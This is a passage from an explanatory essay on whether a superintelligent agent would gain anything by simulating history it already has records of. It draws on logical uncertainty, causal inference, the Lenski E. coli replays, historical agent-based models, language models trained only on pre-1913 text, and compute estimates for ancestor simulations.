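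Forcing a simulation to match known facts can destroy the information the agent wants. Suppose it runs 2,000 simulations, half with good harvests and half with bad ones, and forces a crowd to riot in all of them. A good harvest still looks 50% likely, because riots follow good and bad harvests equally often. To get the right answer, the agent has to weight each run by how likely the riot was without its interference, which is 0.1 after a good harvest and 0.6 after a bad one. Someone who only wants a plausible version of their grandfather back might skip the weighting, but an agent that wants to find something out has to do it.

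Each run does not necessarily improve the next, because the agent may count the same evidence more than once. Suppose it begins a second round with a 14% chance of a good harvest and again keeps only the runs with a riot. The chance falls to 2.7%, then to about 0.5% after a third round. The agent would soon be practically certain of a bad harvest because it had repeatedly counted the same riot, recorded in one line of a chronicle. If it does the calculation correctly, the chance stays at 14% however many rounds it runs.

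Running simulations in further rounds also lets the agent use crude early runs to decide which possibilities to simulate in detail. If hardly any runs produce a riot like the one in the chronicle, it should suspect that its model of riots is wrong. The agent can also use the runs to find out where to look for more evidence. Suppose that, among the runs with a riot, the town imported grain in 20% of those with good harvests and 70% of those with bad ones. The agent now has a reason to dig in the old harbour for signs of imports. If it finds that the town imported grain that year, the chance of a good harvest falls from 14% to about 4.5%. The new evidence comes from the dig, but the agent needs the runs to know where to dig and how much the find should change its mind.

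### Knowing the evidence without knowing what follows from it

A critic could point out that the agent observed nothing while it simulated its 2,000 towns. The 14% follows from what it had at the start, which was the riot, the usual odds of a good harvest, and a model of how townspeople behave. Information theory has a general result to the same effect, the *data processing inequality*. Processing data can't increase the information it carries about its source without new observations. A perfect reasoner with the same evidence and model would have arrived at 14% immediately, without simulating any towns.

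But the agent in the example didn't know the answer was 14% until it had done the runs. This is *logical uncertainty*, which means being unsure what follows from things you already know. Not knowing about the harvest because nobody wrote it down is a different kind of uncertainty.

In 2007, for example, the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues announced that checkers (draughts) is a draw if neither player makes a mistake. The rules had always implied this, so anyone who had read them had all the information required. But it took dozens of computers most of eighteen years to find the answer.

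The standard theory of probability does not allow for this kind of ignorance. The statistician Leonard Savage noted in 1967 that, according to the theory, someone betting on a remote digit of π would have to calculate the digit first, even if the calculation cost more than the prize. Good's theorem about free information likewise assumes that the agent already has the 10% and 60%, which it had to run simulations to get. Good later used the term *dynamic probability* for a probability that changes through thinking alone, as a chess player's estimate of a position does when she analyses it for longer.

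Logical discoveries can matter as much as observations. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more each century than Newton's theory could explain. In November 1915, Albert Einstein calculated that his new theory of gravity accounted for the difference. He had no new observation of Mercury, but the calculation became one of the main reasons for believing the theory. In 1980, the philosopher Clark Glymour asked how it could, since on a simple Bayesian view, an already known fact can't make a theory more probable. Daniel Garber, another philosopher, replied that the new information in 1915 was that Einstein's theory implied the shift.

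The agent similarly learned what its model implied about riots and harvests. The principle behind the dilemma is therefore true only in the sense that a simulation can't produce new evidence. The simulator can still end up knowing more than it did at the start.

### Would a good harvest have prevented the riot?

Now suppose the agent has a record showing that the harvest was bad. It no longer has a reason to reconstruct the harvest, because a simulation with a good harvest would be wrong and one with a bad harvest would only repeat what the agent has already read.

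The agent may still want to know whether a good harvest would have prevented the riot. In 1986, the statistician Paul Holland described the *fundamental problem of causal inference*, which is that we can never observe the same thing both with and without a cause. Even a record that includes every rioter's name and the price of every loaf can't show what people would have done after a good harvest, because the town had only one harvest that year and it was bad.

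Knowing how often riots follow good and bad harvests would let a superintelligence put bounds on the chance that a good harvest would have prevented a particular riot. Imagine 100 towns in similar circumstances. If they all had bad harvests, 60 would riot, and if they all had good harvests, 10 would. At most 10 of those 60 towns would have rioted either way, so a good harvest would have prevented at least 50 of the 60 riots, or 83%. It would have prevented all 60 if the 10 towns that riot after a good harvest would have stayed calm after a bad one, perhaps because a glut ruins their farmers. So the chance that a good harvest would have prevented this particular riot is between 83% and 100%, and more data on how often riots follow each kind of harvest wouldn't narrow the range.

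Elias Bareinboim and colleagues proved in 2022 that, for almost any system of causes, perfect statistics about what happens don't determine what would happen if someone intervened. Even perfect statistics about interventions don't determine what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different.

To get a single figure, the agent needs a model of how hunger leads to riots. The computer scientist Judea Pearl describes how to answer a counterfactual question with such a model in three steps:

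1. Use the evidence about what happened to infer the background conditions.
2. Change the one thing the question is about, leaving those conditions alone.
3. Work out what follows.

An agent with only a chronicle could take the 600 runs in which a bad harvest led to a riot, return each to the moment before the harvest, make the harvest good, and run it forward again with everything else the same, including every random draw. If 60 of the 600 towns still rioted, it would conclude that a good harvest had a 90% chance of preventing the riot. But two models can give the same riot rates and still disagree about this figure, so the agent has to be right about the mechanism as well as the rates.

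An agent with a complete record could skip most of the first step. It would start from the real town's people, debts and grudges instead of 600 towns that might resemble the real one. It could also test its model by hiding the later years of the record from it and checking its predictions against them. Its counterfactual runs would therefore be better than those of an agent without the record. But it would still have to do the second and third steps, which concern events that aren't in the record.

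A good harvest could have come from rain in April, better seed, or locusts flying somewhere else, and each of these would have had other effects. Heavy rain, for example, might also have washed out the road that the tax collectors used. The philosopher David Lewis suggested that we should usually imagine a world that matches ours until shortly before the event, departs from it through a small "miracle", and then follows the normal laws of nature. Many different small miracles could produce a good harvest, so an agent would probably try a range of them and end up with a probability, even if it knew everything about the real town.

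### How often do such things happen?

A defender of the complete-record objection could fairly say that a complete record of Roman history contains many observations rather than one. It covers thousands of towns over hundreds of years, so the agent could count how often riots followed bad harvests.

Counting alone can mislead. Suppose the agent looks up 1,000 harvests, half of them in wartime, when armies tend to ruin the crops.

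| | Bad harvests | Riots after them | Good harvests | Riots after them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War | 400 | 200 | 100 | 50 |
| Peace | 100 | 10 | 400 | 40 |
| Total | 500 | 210 | 500 | 90 |

Suppose war causes both bad harvests and riots, and hunger makes no difference. Riots follow 50% of harvests in wartime and 10% in peacetime, whether the harvests are good or bad. Because bad harvests are more common in wartime, riots follow 42% of the bad harvests but only 18% of the good ones, so bad harvests seem to cause riots.

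An agent with a complete record would know which towns were at war, so it could make the right comparison. It would be much better placed than modern historians, who often don't know what else was happening in a town. For events as common as riots, it might well learn what it wanted without simulating anything.

It is harder to estimate how likely an event was if it happened only once. The agent has only one history, and an event that occurred in it might have had a 95% chance or a 5% chance, since an event with a 5% chance still happens one time in twenty. A more detailed record of the event doesn't give the agent a second case to compare it with.

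In *Exploring Alternative Ancient Histories*, Bennett discusses why no second Roman empire ever arose in Europe, a question from the historian Walter Scheidel's book *The Escape from Rome*. An agent with a complete record could say exactly how Justinian, Charlemagne and Napoleon each fell short. It still wouldn't know whether Europe was always likely to remain divided or whether one of them nearly succeeded. Bennett thinks computers have become indispensable for questions about how societies change over long periods. He adds that simulating such changes requires a logical and often quantitative understanding of the processes involved. A complete record would make that understanding easier to get, but wouldn't replace it.

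A superintelligence would also struggle to learn from its own history how often civilisations like its makers' go on to build a superintelligence. Whether the chance is 1% or 90%, any superintelligence that looks back will find that its makers succeeded. It can therefore infer very little about the chance from its own existence, at least if it ignores the possibility that more superintelligences exist where the chance is higher. It might find some evidence in the details, such as how many times its makers came close to a nuclear war. But to turn those near misses into a probability, it has to estimate how each of them could have gone.

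Bostrom had this kind of question in mind in 2011, when he told Scientific American that he would like to rerun human history. He imagined evacuating everyone from the Earth except for a few bands of hunter-gatherers, erasing every trace of civilisation, waiting several thousand years, recording the results, and repeating the process. With enough repetitions, he said, we could find out how much of the large-scale course of history is accidental, whether people nearly always make the same basic discoveries, and how often an effective world government emerges and how long it lasts. If the reruns went past our own stage of development, we could also see how often technology wipes people out, and what the survivors did differently.

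Bostrom suggested that a civilisation with superintelligent machines could find general patterns in history faster and with fewer resources by running simulations, varying the starting conditions slightly each time. Simulating every molecule would be infeasible, but he thought that finding these patterns wouldn't require it. If that is the aim, the simulated history doesn't have to match the real one. A complete record of real history wouldn't be enough, because it covers only one run and Bostrom wants many.

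His remarks in the interview don't fit easily with his 2003 suggestion that ancestor simulations might have negligible scientific value for posthumans. The two may be compatible, because in the interview he was listing things that we would like to know, and a far better mind might already have worked them out. But then it would have done so using something other than a record of its own past.

### When the agent also knows the laws

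The objector's best reply is to suppose that, besides the record, the agent has complete knowledge of the laws of nature and of the exact state of the world on the day before the harvest. Then there is only one way things could have gone if the harvest had been good, or one exact set of probabilities if the laws involve chance. The facts the agent already has settle every counterfactual question about the town. They also settle every question about frequencies, once the agent has specified which starting conditions to count. The objector can then ask what the agent could still have to learn.

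Let $s$ be the state of the world just before the harvest, and let $F$ be the laws, which turn the state at one moment into the state at the next. The actual history is then

$$s,\; F(s),\; F(F(s)),\; \dots$$

and a complete record is a list of these states. Now let $s'$ be the same state with a change that makes the harvest good. The history the agent is asking about is

$$s',\; F(s'),\; F(F(s')),\; \dots$$

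The laws and $s'$ determine every item in this second list, but the record contains none of them, except any states the two histories share. The agent has to calculate whether the town riots. It is in the same position as someone who knows the rules of checkers but doesn't know that the game is a draw.

The agent also could not keep a list of all the alternatives in case it needed them. A history with just 100 turning points, each with two possible outcomes, has about $10^{30}$ versions.

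Such an answer can still be useful. Suppose the agent governs towns much like the Roman one, where half of all harvests are bad and a riot uses up 100 units of its resources. It could build a granary in each town, using 15 units a year per granary, but it isn't sure whether hunger causes riots. If bad harvests raise the chance of a riot from 10% to 60%, and a granary prevents this, then each granary saves 25 units a year. If hunger doesn't cause riots, the granary saves nothing.

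If both possibilities seem equally likely, a granary saves 12.5 units on average, which is less than it costs, so the agent shouldn't build any. If the agent works out the answer first, it will build granaries only where they help. This has a 50% chance of gaining it 10 units per town per year, and otherwise gains it nothing. The calculation is therefore worth 5 units per town per year, even though the answer already followed from what the agent knew. Whether the agent should do the calculation depends on the resources it takes, as it does for Savage's bettor.

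The objector might accept that the agent has to calculate but deny that it has to simulate. A better thinker does not necessarily simulate more, although some people who expect historical simulations say it must, because they regard all thinking about the past as a rough kind of simulation. For example, a computer program could test whether a 100-digit number is prime by dividing it by every number from 2 up to its square root. If the number is prime, this takes about $10^{50}$ divisions, too many for the program ever to finish. Mathematicians have faster tests that give the answer in a fraction of a second, so anyone who uses one knows what the slow program would output without running it.

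The fast test doesn't simulate the slow program merely by giving the same output. If every method that gets the right answer counted as a simulation, the claim that a superintelligence would simulate history would mean only that it would think about history. A historical simulation has to model the course of events. If the agent could prove from a few facts about grain prices that the town wouldn't have rioted, it would have its answer without a simulation.

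No method can predict every process much faster than running it. In the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway, the squares of a grid switch on and off according to a few simple rules, and people have shown how to build a computer out of these squares. If some method could always predict the grid vastly faster than running it, we could use the same method to speed up every computer program. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965 that this is impossible, because some problems can't be solved much faster than a certain rate by any method. There may still be a faster method for predicting Roman riots, and an agent may be able to answer most of its questions about them with a fairly coarse model. But knowing the laws and the starting state doesn't guarantee that it will always have a quick method.

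The complete-record objection succeeds outright only if the agent has both a record of the past and the answer to every question about counterfactuals or frequencies that could affect one of its decisions. An ideal reasoner that instantly knew all the consequences of its knowledge would have these answers, but it would also have no need to analyse a chess position or test a bridge design. No physical agent can be like that, because calculation takes time and energy. A real agent might have found a shortcut to each answer. Or it might have run the simulations earlier and kept the results, in which case it would have no reason to run them again.

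## What replays and simulations of the past have taught so far

Researchers have sometimes rerun or modelled a past they already had records of. These projects are a modest practical test of the complete-record objection, because if there is nothing to learn from rerunning a well-recorded past, researchers should have learned nothing new from them. The best of these records is a collection of frozen bacteria.

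### Restarting evolution from a freezer

In 1988, the biologist Richard Lenski founded twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from a single clone. They were identical except for a harmless genetic marker in half of them. Every day, his lab moves 1% of each population into fresh liquid, where the bacteria multiply a hundredfold in about 6.6 doublings. Every 500 generations, the lab freezes a sample of each population. The bacteria survive freezing, so a researcher can thaw a sample from generation 10,000 and let it evolve again.

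The liquid contains a little glucose, which the bacteria eat, and about twelve times as much citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't eat when oxygen is present. For more than 30,000 generations, no population used the citrate. Just before generation 31,500, bacteria that could use it weakly appeared in one population. Shortly after generation 33,000, descendants that used it well took over, and the population grew several times larger.

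In *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008) asked whether the trait's appearance depended on the population's earlier history. The trait might have required one extremely rare mutation that could have happened in any of the populations at any time, or it might have been able to evolve only in bacteria that already had certain other mutations. Both explanations fit the fact that the trait appeared once, late, in one population out of twelve.

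The two explanations predict different results from restarting evolution at different generations. If the trait needs only one rare mutation, the original ancestor should be as likely to evolve it as a descendant from generation 30,000. *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population* (Blount, 2011) reports that no citrate-eaters appeared among 8.4 trillion ancestral cells, or among 9 trillion cells from 60 clones taken from the first 15,000 generations. Later clones evolved the trait significantly more often, though still rarely, so one or more earlier mutations had made it more likely to evolve.

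The 8.4 trillion failures put a rough upper limit on the ancestor's chance of evolving the trait. If each cell had a chance $r$ of producing it, the probability of seeing no cases among $n$ cells would be about $e^{-rn}$. That probability falls to 5% when $rn$ is about 3, so an $r$ above roughly one in 2.8 trillion is implausible under the conditions of the test.

Researchers also learned a lot by sequencing the frozen samples, without replaying evolution from them. Blount, Barrick and colleagues (2012), in *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population*, sequenced bacteria from different dates. They found that the duplication of a stretch of DNA had put a citrate-transporting gene next to a genetic switch that is on when oxygen is present, and that at least three separate branches of the family tree had coexisted for more than 10,000 generations before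 the duplication. From the sequences, they could tell which mutation produced the ability to grow on citrate and in which branch, but they needed the replays to find out whether earlier mutations had made it more likely.

A defender of the complete-record objection could reply that the freezer is more than a record. It contains living bacteria, and when someone thaws them, real chemistry determines what happens next. Nobody had to model the bacteria, so the replays don't show how accurate a computer simulation would be. But they are a clear example of people with an excellent record still having to run an experiment to answer a question about alternatives.

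### A dispute about what the replays proved

In *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018) tried to find out what the earlier mutations had done. They inserted the key gene arrangement into the original ancestor and 23 other clones from before the trait evolved, then let each altered strain compete with its unaltered version.

The researchers expected the arrangement to become more useful as the population evolved. But it probably already gave the ancestor a slight advantage, of about 1%. In a late strain that was ready to evolve the trait, the advantage was about 2.4%. In 11 of the 23 clones, however, it was harmful, and in five of these it reduced competitive fitness by more than 20%.

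The researchers think early citrate-eaters would have lost out to bacteria with mutations that made them much better at using glucose. Some of those glucose mutations also made citrate use harmful. A weak citrate-eater could survive long enough to improve only after further mutations had removed the harm and the competition had slowed. The 2008 replays had shown that history mattered, but to work out how, the researchers had to put a gene arrangement into bacteria that had never had it.

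Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016), in *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection*, obtained 46 independent citrate-eating mutants, some in as few as 12 generations. They concluded that the trait was rare in Lenski's experiment because of the conditions there. In some of their cultures, citrate was the only food. In others, they added a little glucose or glycerol but moved the bacteria to fresh liquid once a week instead of every day. A mutant that could eat citrate then had days to grow while its competitors had nothing to eat.

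They also tested Lenski's ancestral strain in a liquid they describe as equivalent to his. With weekly transfers, the strain evolved the trait in nine weeks, or about 54 generations at their rate of six a week.

The finding that earlier mutations mattered in Lenski's experiment still stands. The ancestral strain was very unlikely to evolve the trait with daily transfers but could evolve it fairly quickly with weekly ones. Van Hofwegen and colleagues are right, though, that the long wait doesn't mean the trait is hard to evolve in general. A superintelligence that reran a history only under its original conditions could make the same mistake and judge an outcome nearly impossible when a small change to those conditions would have made it common.

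### Did everyone have to leave the valley?

Archaeologists can't rerun a village's history, so they build models of it. Ancestral Pueblo farmers lived in Long House Valley, in what is now northeastern Arizona, until they abandoned it around 1300. The climate had become worse for farming, and researchers wanted to know whether that alone explained why everyone left.

In 2002, Robert Axtell and colleagues published a well-known attempt to answer this. Their program, Artificial Anasazi, is an *agent-based model*, meaning it simulates many separate decision-makers whose actions together produce the overall result. Each agent is a household that chooses a plot, grows maize and may split off new households. A household whose harvest is too poor looks for a better plot and disappears from the valley if it can't find one.

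*Evolutionary model discovery of causal factors behind the socio-agricultural behavior* describes the data behind the model. The data cover the years 800 to 1350 and include annual figures for water sources and estimated soil dryness at each place on the map. Excavations provide an estimate of how many households lived in the valley each year, which researchers can compare with the simulated number.

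With suitable settings, Axtell's team reproduced the main rise and fall of the population. But their simulated valley didn't empty completely, whereas excavations show that the real one did. The model suggests that the land could still have fed a smaller population after 1300, and that poor harvests alone don't explain why the last families left. They may have gone for social reasons, such as having too few neighbours left to keep the community going.

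Critics object that the model is only one possible explanation, since different rules for the households might produce an equally good match. *Evolutionary model discovery* treats this as an advantage, because researchers can use the model as a base for testing other rules, such as different ways of choosing a plot.

Marco Janssen, who rebuilt the program in 2009, made a more damaging criticism. He found that the good match depended mainly on two settings that adjust how many people the land could support. Assuming that the population always equalled that number gave nearly as good a match as simulating the households' decisions. The model's conclusion about the valley might still be right, but it depends much more on the estimates of maize yields than on the simulated people.

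### Horses, camels and empires

Models of larger regions usually leave out households. In 2013, Peter Turchin (not the Alexey Turchin who listed uses for simulations) and colleagues published a model of how large states spread across Africa, Europe and Asia between 1500 BCE and 1500 CE. In it, warfare spreads from the steppe, the grasslands where mounted nomads lived, and pushes farming societies to develop traits that help large groups cooperate.

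Researchers test such a model by dividing the map into regions and comparing how much of the period each region spent inside a large state in the simulation and in the historical record. Peter Turchin's model accounted for up to 65% of the variation between regions. Bennett (2022), in *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states*, thinks it achieved this partly by unrealistic means. The model started the military pressure everywhere on the steppe at once, in 1500 BCE, and generated thousands of tiny, short-lived states that don't appear in the historical record. It also didn't reproduce the sudden growth of the largest states after 600 BCE.

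In Bennett's own model, the agents are states and nomadic tribes. A state conquers its neighbours until rivals, bad terrain or the difficulty of supplying distant troops stops it. Its warrior class keeps growing, and once a region has 85% of the warriors it can support, the state splits and the halves fight a civil war. Meanwhile, cavalry spreads slowly across the steppe from around the Black and Caspian Seas. Nomads extort the nearest farming states, which improve their armies in response, and their neighbours then have to do the same.

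Over 32 runs, this model accounted for 73% of the variation between regions. Bennett then changed one thing at a time, as in a counterfactual run:

| Change | Result in the model |
|---|---|
| Nomads pose no threat | No very large states arise |
| Armies everywhere improve slowly as world population grows, without nomads | Fairly large states fill the land, but none dominates |
| Near Eastern states adopt camels 300 years later | States spread more slowly into Europe and India |
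| Nomads near China invent cavalry first | A large east Asian state arises about 200 years earlier, and none arises in southwest Asia |

The historical record already suggested that large farming states tend to arise near large groups of nomads, but it did not show whether the nomads were necessary. Repeated runs also show how often different outcomes occur. In about one run in eight, states from the Fertile Crescent expanded south, away from the steppe. The first large nomadic confederation then appeared later, and sometimes in east Asia instead.

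The 73% figure makes the model look better tested than it is, because Bennett used the history it had to match when he built it. He gave the model the real geography, the places where the first states arose and the dates when farming improved in different regions. He also chose some settings because they reproduced known events. For example, nomads in the model form a confederation once the states they can extort contain about 6 million people, a threshold he chose because it makes the first confederation appear at the right time.

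The settings do constrain one another, however. When Bennett delayed the camels, he could get the first western confederation back on schedule by lowering the threshold to 4 million, but then a confederation usually appeared in east Asia about 300 years too early. A modeller with only one region to match could have hidden the error in the camels' timing by adjusting the threshold.

The model's biggest failure is that it fills Europe after 500 CE with a few very large states, when the real Europe had many smaller ones. If a superintelligence used this model to estimate the probability of a second Roman empire, its estimate would be far too high. Bennett says the model needs other mechanisms to explain the difference.

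A model can also rule out an explanation. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, a review of mathematical and statistical work on history, highlights a study by Kondor and Turchin. They tested whether exhausted soil could explain the cycles of population growth and collapse in early farming societies, and concluded that it couldn't. A model used this way only has to show what the proposed cause would do.

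### Language models that stop at a date

A modern historian trying to judge how likely a great European war seemed in 1913 can't forget that one began the following year. An ordinary language model has a similar problem because it was trained on millions of pages about the war, so any foresight it seems to show could just be memory. Researchers call this *lookahead bias*, and some have tried to avoid it by training models only on old text.

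Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a model called TypewriterLM on about 54 billion tokens (words and parts of words) of English text from 1700 to 1913. Developers often use answers written by a modern AI in the later stage of training, when a model learns to follow instructions. To keep modern ideas out, Luo and colleagues instead took the answers from old documents and rejected any that used words from outside the source passage, apart from a short list of common ones like "the".

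They then asked TypewriterLM and several similar models about 1,744 events between 1700 and 2025. Questions about events before a model's cutoff test its knowledge, while a correct answer about a later event suggests a leak. In the figures below, an answer counts as correct if it adds accurate information beyond what was in the question, even if it gets the year wrong.

| Model | Last year of training text | Earlier events recalled | Later events recalled |
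|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie-1930 | 1930 | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 0.5% | 0.0% |

TypewriterLM's 0.6% leak is about seven events out of 1,168. If a correct answer must also include the year, the leak falls to about one event, but the model's recall of earlier events also falls, to 6.2%.

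The models that leaked the least about the future also had the least knowledge overall. TimeCapsuleLLM leaked nothing, but it could hardly answer questions about the past either, so the absence of leaks is only weak evidence that its training text contained no later material. Luo and colleagues expect leaks to get worse as models grow, and they note that Talkie-1930 correctly identified the American president of 1936.

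Two of TypewriterLM's leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, were traced to library catalogues. A catalogue may list a journal under the year it began, so a volume from the 1960s can be mistaken for a publication from before 1913. This kind of error can be fixed, but it would be harder to detect whether a model had absorbed later social values, because no simple factual question would reveal them.

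Training only on old text also produces weaker models. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) describes GPT-1914, a small model trained only on books from 1880 to 1914, at an estimated cost of $1,440. It imitated the style of the period much better than a modern model did, but its writing was less coherent. Old text can also cover the past narrowly. Nearly 98% of TypewriterLM's training text comes from books in Harvard's libraries, so the model has learned very little from people whose words never got into a book.

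Researchers might eventually use such models for counterfactual questions. You could train a model on everything written before the battle of Waterloo in 1815, then train it further on invented newspaper reports of a victory by Napoleon, and ask it to predict what happens next in Europe. But a modern writer, human or AI, would have to write those reports knowing that Napoleon lost. If the invented reports differ subtly from genuine ones, the model might detect the difference.

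Luo and colleagues suggest using their model, TypewriterLM, to make forecasts from a past date, but they didn't score any forecasts. They tested its recall and how low a probability it assigned to later events. The results are evidence that researchers can remove most hindsight from a model, but not yet that the model can be used to predict how a different past would have gone.

### Simulated people who are too much alike

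Other researchers use language models to simulate individual people. In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave each transcript to a language model, which then answered survey questions as that person. The models matched the participants' answers 85% as well as the participants matched their own answers when they retook the survey two weeks later.

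This result is impressive, but it took two hours of conversation with each person, and people from the distant past can't be interviewed. When a model knows only a person's age, sex, income and politics, it has to rely on what such people are typically like. James Bisbee and colleagues tested this approach against American election surveys in work published in 2024. The averages were close to the real ones, but the simulated answers varied too little, and the relationships between them were often wrong.

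A survey of possible histories could greatly underestimate how often rare events happen if the simulated people vary too little, even if every average is correct. Suppose that a town's level of anger varies from year to year in a bell curve, and that people riot when it is at least two standard deviations above average, which happens about one year in 44. If the simulated townspeople are too alike, so that the town's anger varies only half as much, the level needed for a riot is four standard deviations above average, and the simulated town riots only about one year in 32,000.

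Hindsight is also a problem when language models replay history. In 2023, Wenyue Hua and colleagues had language models play the countries involved in the two world wars and in a much older series of wars in China. If models playing the powers of 1914 form the historical alliances and go to war, they may be reasoning from the situation or repeating what they have read about the war. Hiding the countries' names doesn't fully solve this, since a model could recognise the year from the assassination of an heir to a throne. A model trained only on text from before the war would provide a fairer test, but the models of this kind built so far struggle to recall even well-known events from before their training text ends.

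### From these cases to whole civilisations

The bacterial replays suggest another difficulty for a superintelligence that wants to learn about other civilisations. In *Contingency and determinism in evolution*, Blount and colleagues (2018) review many such experiments alongside comparisons between species in nature. They report that evolution often repeats itself when the starting populations are closely related, and that different outcomes become more likely the longer the populations have been diverging. Lenski's twelve populations, for instance, shared an ancestor, and all became fitter and grew larger cells. If the same is true of civilisations, a superintelligence that simulates many variations on its own past will see more repetition than it would find among real civilisations that began separately.

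All of these projects are also tiny compared with a detailed simulation of a civilisation. The bacterial replays involved trillions of cells, but in a controlled environment with two main sources of food. Bennett covered three thousand years with a model that contains no individual people. Park's simulated people answered questions, but they weren't simulated living together for a century. So nobody knows whether millions of interacting people could be simulated accurately enough to learn how their history would have gone.

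The fact that human researchers found these reruns worthwhile is only weak evidence that a superintelligence would. Blount thawed the bacteria because nobody could work out from their genes how likely their descendants were to evolve the trait. A superintelligence might be able to, in which case it would have no reason to rerun the experiment.

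## Whether detailed simulation is the cheapest way to the answer

Even if a superintelligence could learn something useful by simulating history, it would prefer any method that gave the same answer with fewer resources. Whether it would run detailed simulations therefore depends on how much computing they take and how good the substitutes are.

### How much computing human history takes

Bostrom estimates the computing needed to simulate the whole mental history of humankind by multiplying 100 billion people by 50 years of life each, 30 million seconds per year, and $10^{14}$ to $10^{17}$ operations per second for each brain. The lower figure for the brain comes from scaling up a program that does the same job as a small piece of the retina. The higher one comes from the number of synapses and how often they fire. He ignores the senses because they take in at most about $10^8$ bits per second,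 very little compared with what the brain does.

He gives the result as $10^{33}$ to $10^{36}$ operations. In fact his numbers multiply to about fifteen times that:

$$10^{11} \times 50 \times (3 \times 10^{7}) \times 10^{14} = 1.5 \times 10^{34}$$

With the higher figure for the brain, the product is $1.5 \times 10^{37}$. The slip hardly affects his argument, which he says would hold despite an error of several orders of magnitude. He compares the result with the speed of a computer as massive as a large planet, which could do roughly $10^{42}$ operations per second using designs we already understand. This computer could simulate our entire mental history in a millionth of a second by his figures, or in at most fifteen millionths by the corrected ones.

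A young superintelligence would have much less computing power. One of today's largest AI data centres can do very roughly $10^{21}$ operations per second. At that speed, even the number of operations in the lower corrected figure would take nearly half a million years.

### How many runs a survey needs

A survey of possible histories needs many runs. If an outcome has probability $p$ and the agent does $n$ independent runs, the standard error of its estimate (the typical size of the error due to chance) is

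$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Suppose 1% of civilisations produce a hostile superintelligence, and the agent wants to estimate that rate with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points. It then needs about 10,000 runs. By Bostrom's figures, these take $10^{37}$ to $10^{40}$ operations, or at most a hundredth of a second on the planet-sized computer. With the corrected product, they take at most about a seventh of a second. The 100 million runs needed to study a one-in-a-million outcome would take at most 25 minutes.

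### What the estimate leaves out

Bostrom's estimate covers little besides human brains, because his simulator only has to stop the inhabitants from noticing anything odd. An agent that wants to know about civilisations elsewhere can't assume they have human brains. It could invent other intelligent species, though the survey would then depend on its guesses about which species are likely, or it could simulate their evolution.

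Simulating evolution would take far more computing than simulating human history. Biologists often estimate that about $10^{19}$ insects are alive at any time, and a fruit fly has roughly 100,000 neurons. Bostrom's figures for the brain imply 1,000 to a million operations per second per neuron. At that rate, simulating the brains of all the insects in the last 400 million years would take about $10^{43}$ to $10^{46}$ operations. The planet-sized computer would need between 12 seconds and about three hours for one run, and between a day and a half and four years for 10,000 runs. This leaves out the insects' bodies and all other animals, plants and microbes.

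Simulating the physical surroundings might take very little computing or a great deal. Suppose the agent divides the atmosphere into boxes 100 metres across and uses 1,000 operations per box for each second of weather. The whole planet would then take about $10^{16}$ operations per second, which is within the range of Bostrom's estimates for a single human brain. But there are about $10^{30}$ bacteria on Earth. If each took 1,000 operations per second, simulating them all for one second would take as much computing as Bostrom's lower figure for all of human history. An epidemic can begin with a mutation in one bacterium, but the agent could avoid simulating every bacterium by introducing mutations at random, if it knew the right rate.

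Another omission is the computing needed to simulate a civilisation's machines, which Bostrom notes might eventually exceed the computing needed for its brains. He adds that simulating even one posthuman civilisation might take a prohibitive amount of computing. If a simulated civilisation built its own planet-sized computer and ran it constantly, the simulator's computer would need at least a second for each simulated second, unless the simulator found a shortcut. Tallinn's search for superintelligent partners would therefore take an especially large amount of computing.

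### Leaving things out on purpose

Models that predict which trees will take over after a fire don't include everything in the forest. Leaving out some processes makes a model predict the wrong trend, but leaving out others barely changes how uncertain the forecast is. A model detailed enough to contain animals with awareness would use an enormous amount of computing power without improving the forecast.

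A coarse model of a civilisation could save a similar amount of work. Suppose it divides a planet into a million districts and updates the population, food and soldiers in each one every day for 5,000 years. At 1,000 operations per update, a run takes about $2 \times 10^{15}$ operations, which a single modern AI chip can do in less than a minute. Bostrom's corrected lower figure for one detailed history is about eight billion billion times as large.

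It is hard to know which rules to give the districts. In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas pointed out that relationships in past economic data may break down when a government changes its policy, because people change their behaviour in response. The same problem affects counterfactual runs and surveys. Bennett, for example, fitted the threshold at which nomads form a confederation to one history on one planet, and we have little reason to expect that threshold to hold on a planet without horses.

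A simulation that starts from neurons doesn't need such a rule. If the agent knows how brains work, it can put simulated people in unfamiliar circumstances and see what they do. This is probably the best reason to simulate in detail, since a superintelligence might understand neurons accurately long before it had reliable laws of politics.

The agent could also use a few detailed runs to correct a coarse model. The mathematician Michael Giles described a general method of this kind in 2008. The agent runs both models from the same starting conditions, measures the average difference between their results, and adds this difference to the average result of a very large number of coarse runs. If the two models disagree about the outcome of only one history in a thousand, about 1,000 detailed runs, together with the coarse ones, give the same accuracy as 10,000 detailed runs alone. The better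 the coarse model, the fewer detailed runs the agent needs, though it has to do some to find out how good the coarse model is.

### Answers that don't require a history

Mathematics sometimes gives the result of a process without running it, as with the fast tests for prime numbers. Suppose two empires have ten provinces between them, each war transfers one province, and both sides are always equally likely to win. A formula shows that an empire that starts with three provinces has a 30% chance of ending up with all ten, so an agent does not need to simulate thousands of series of wars to find out. If the chance of winning depends on harvests, alliances and the emperor's health, there may be no such formula.

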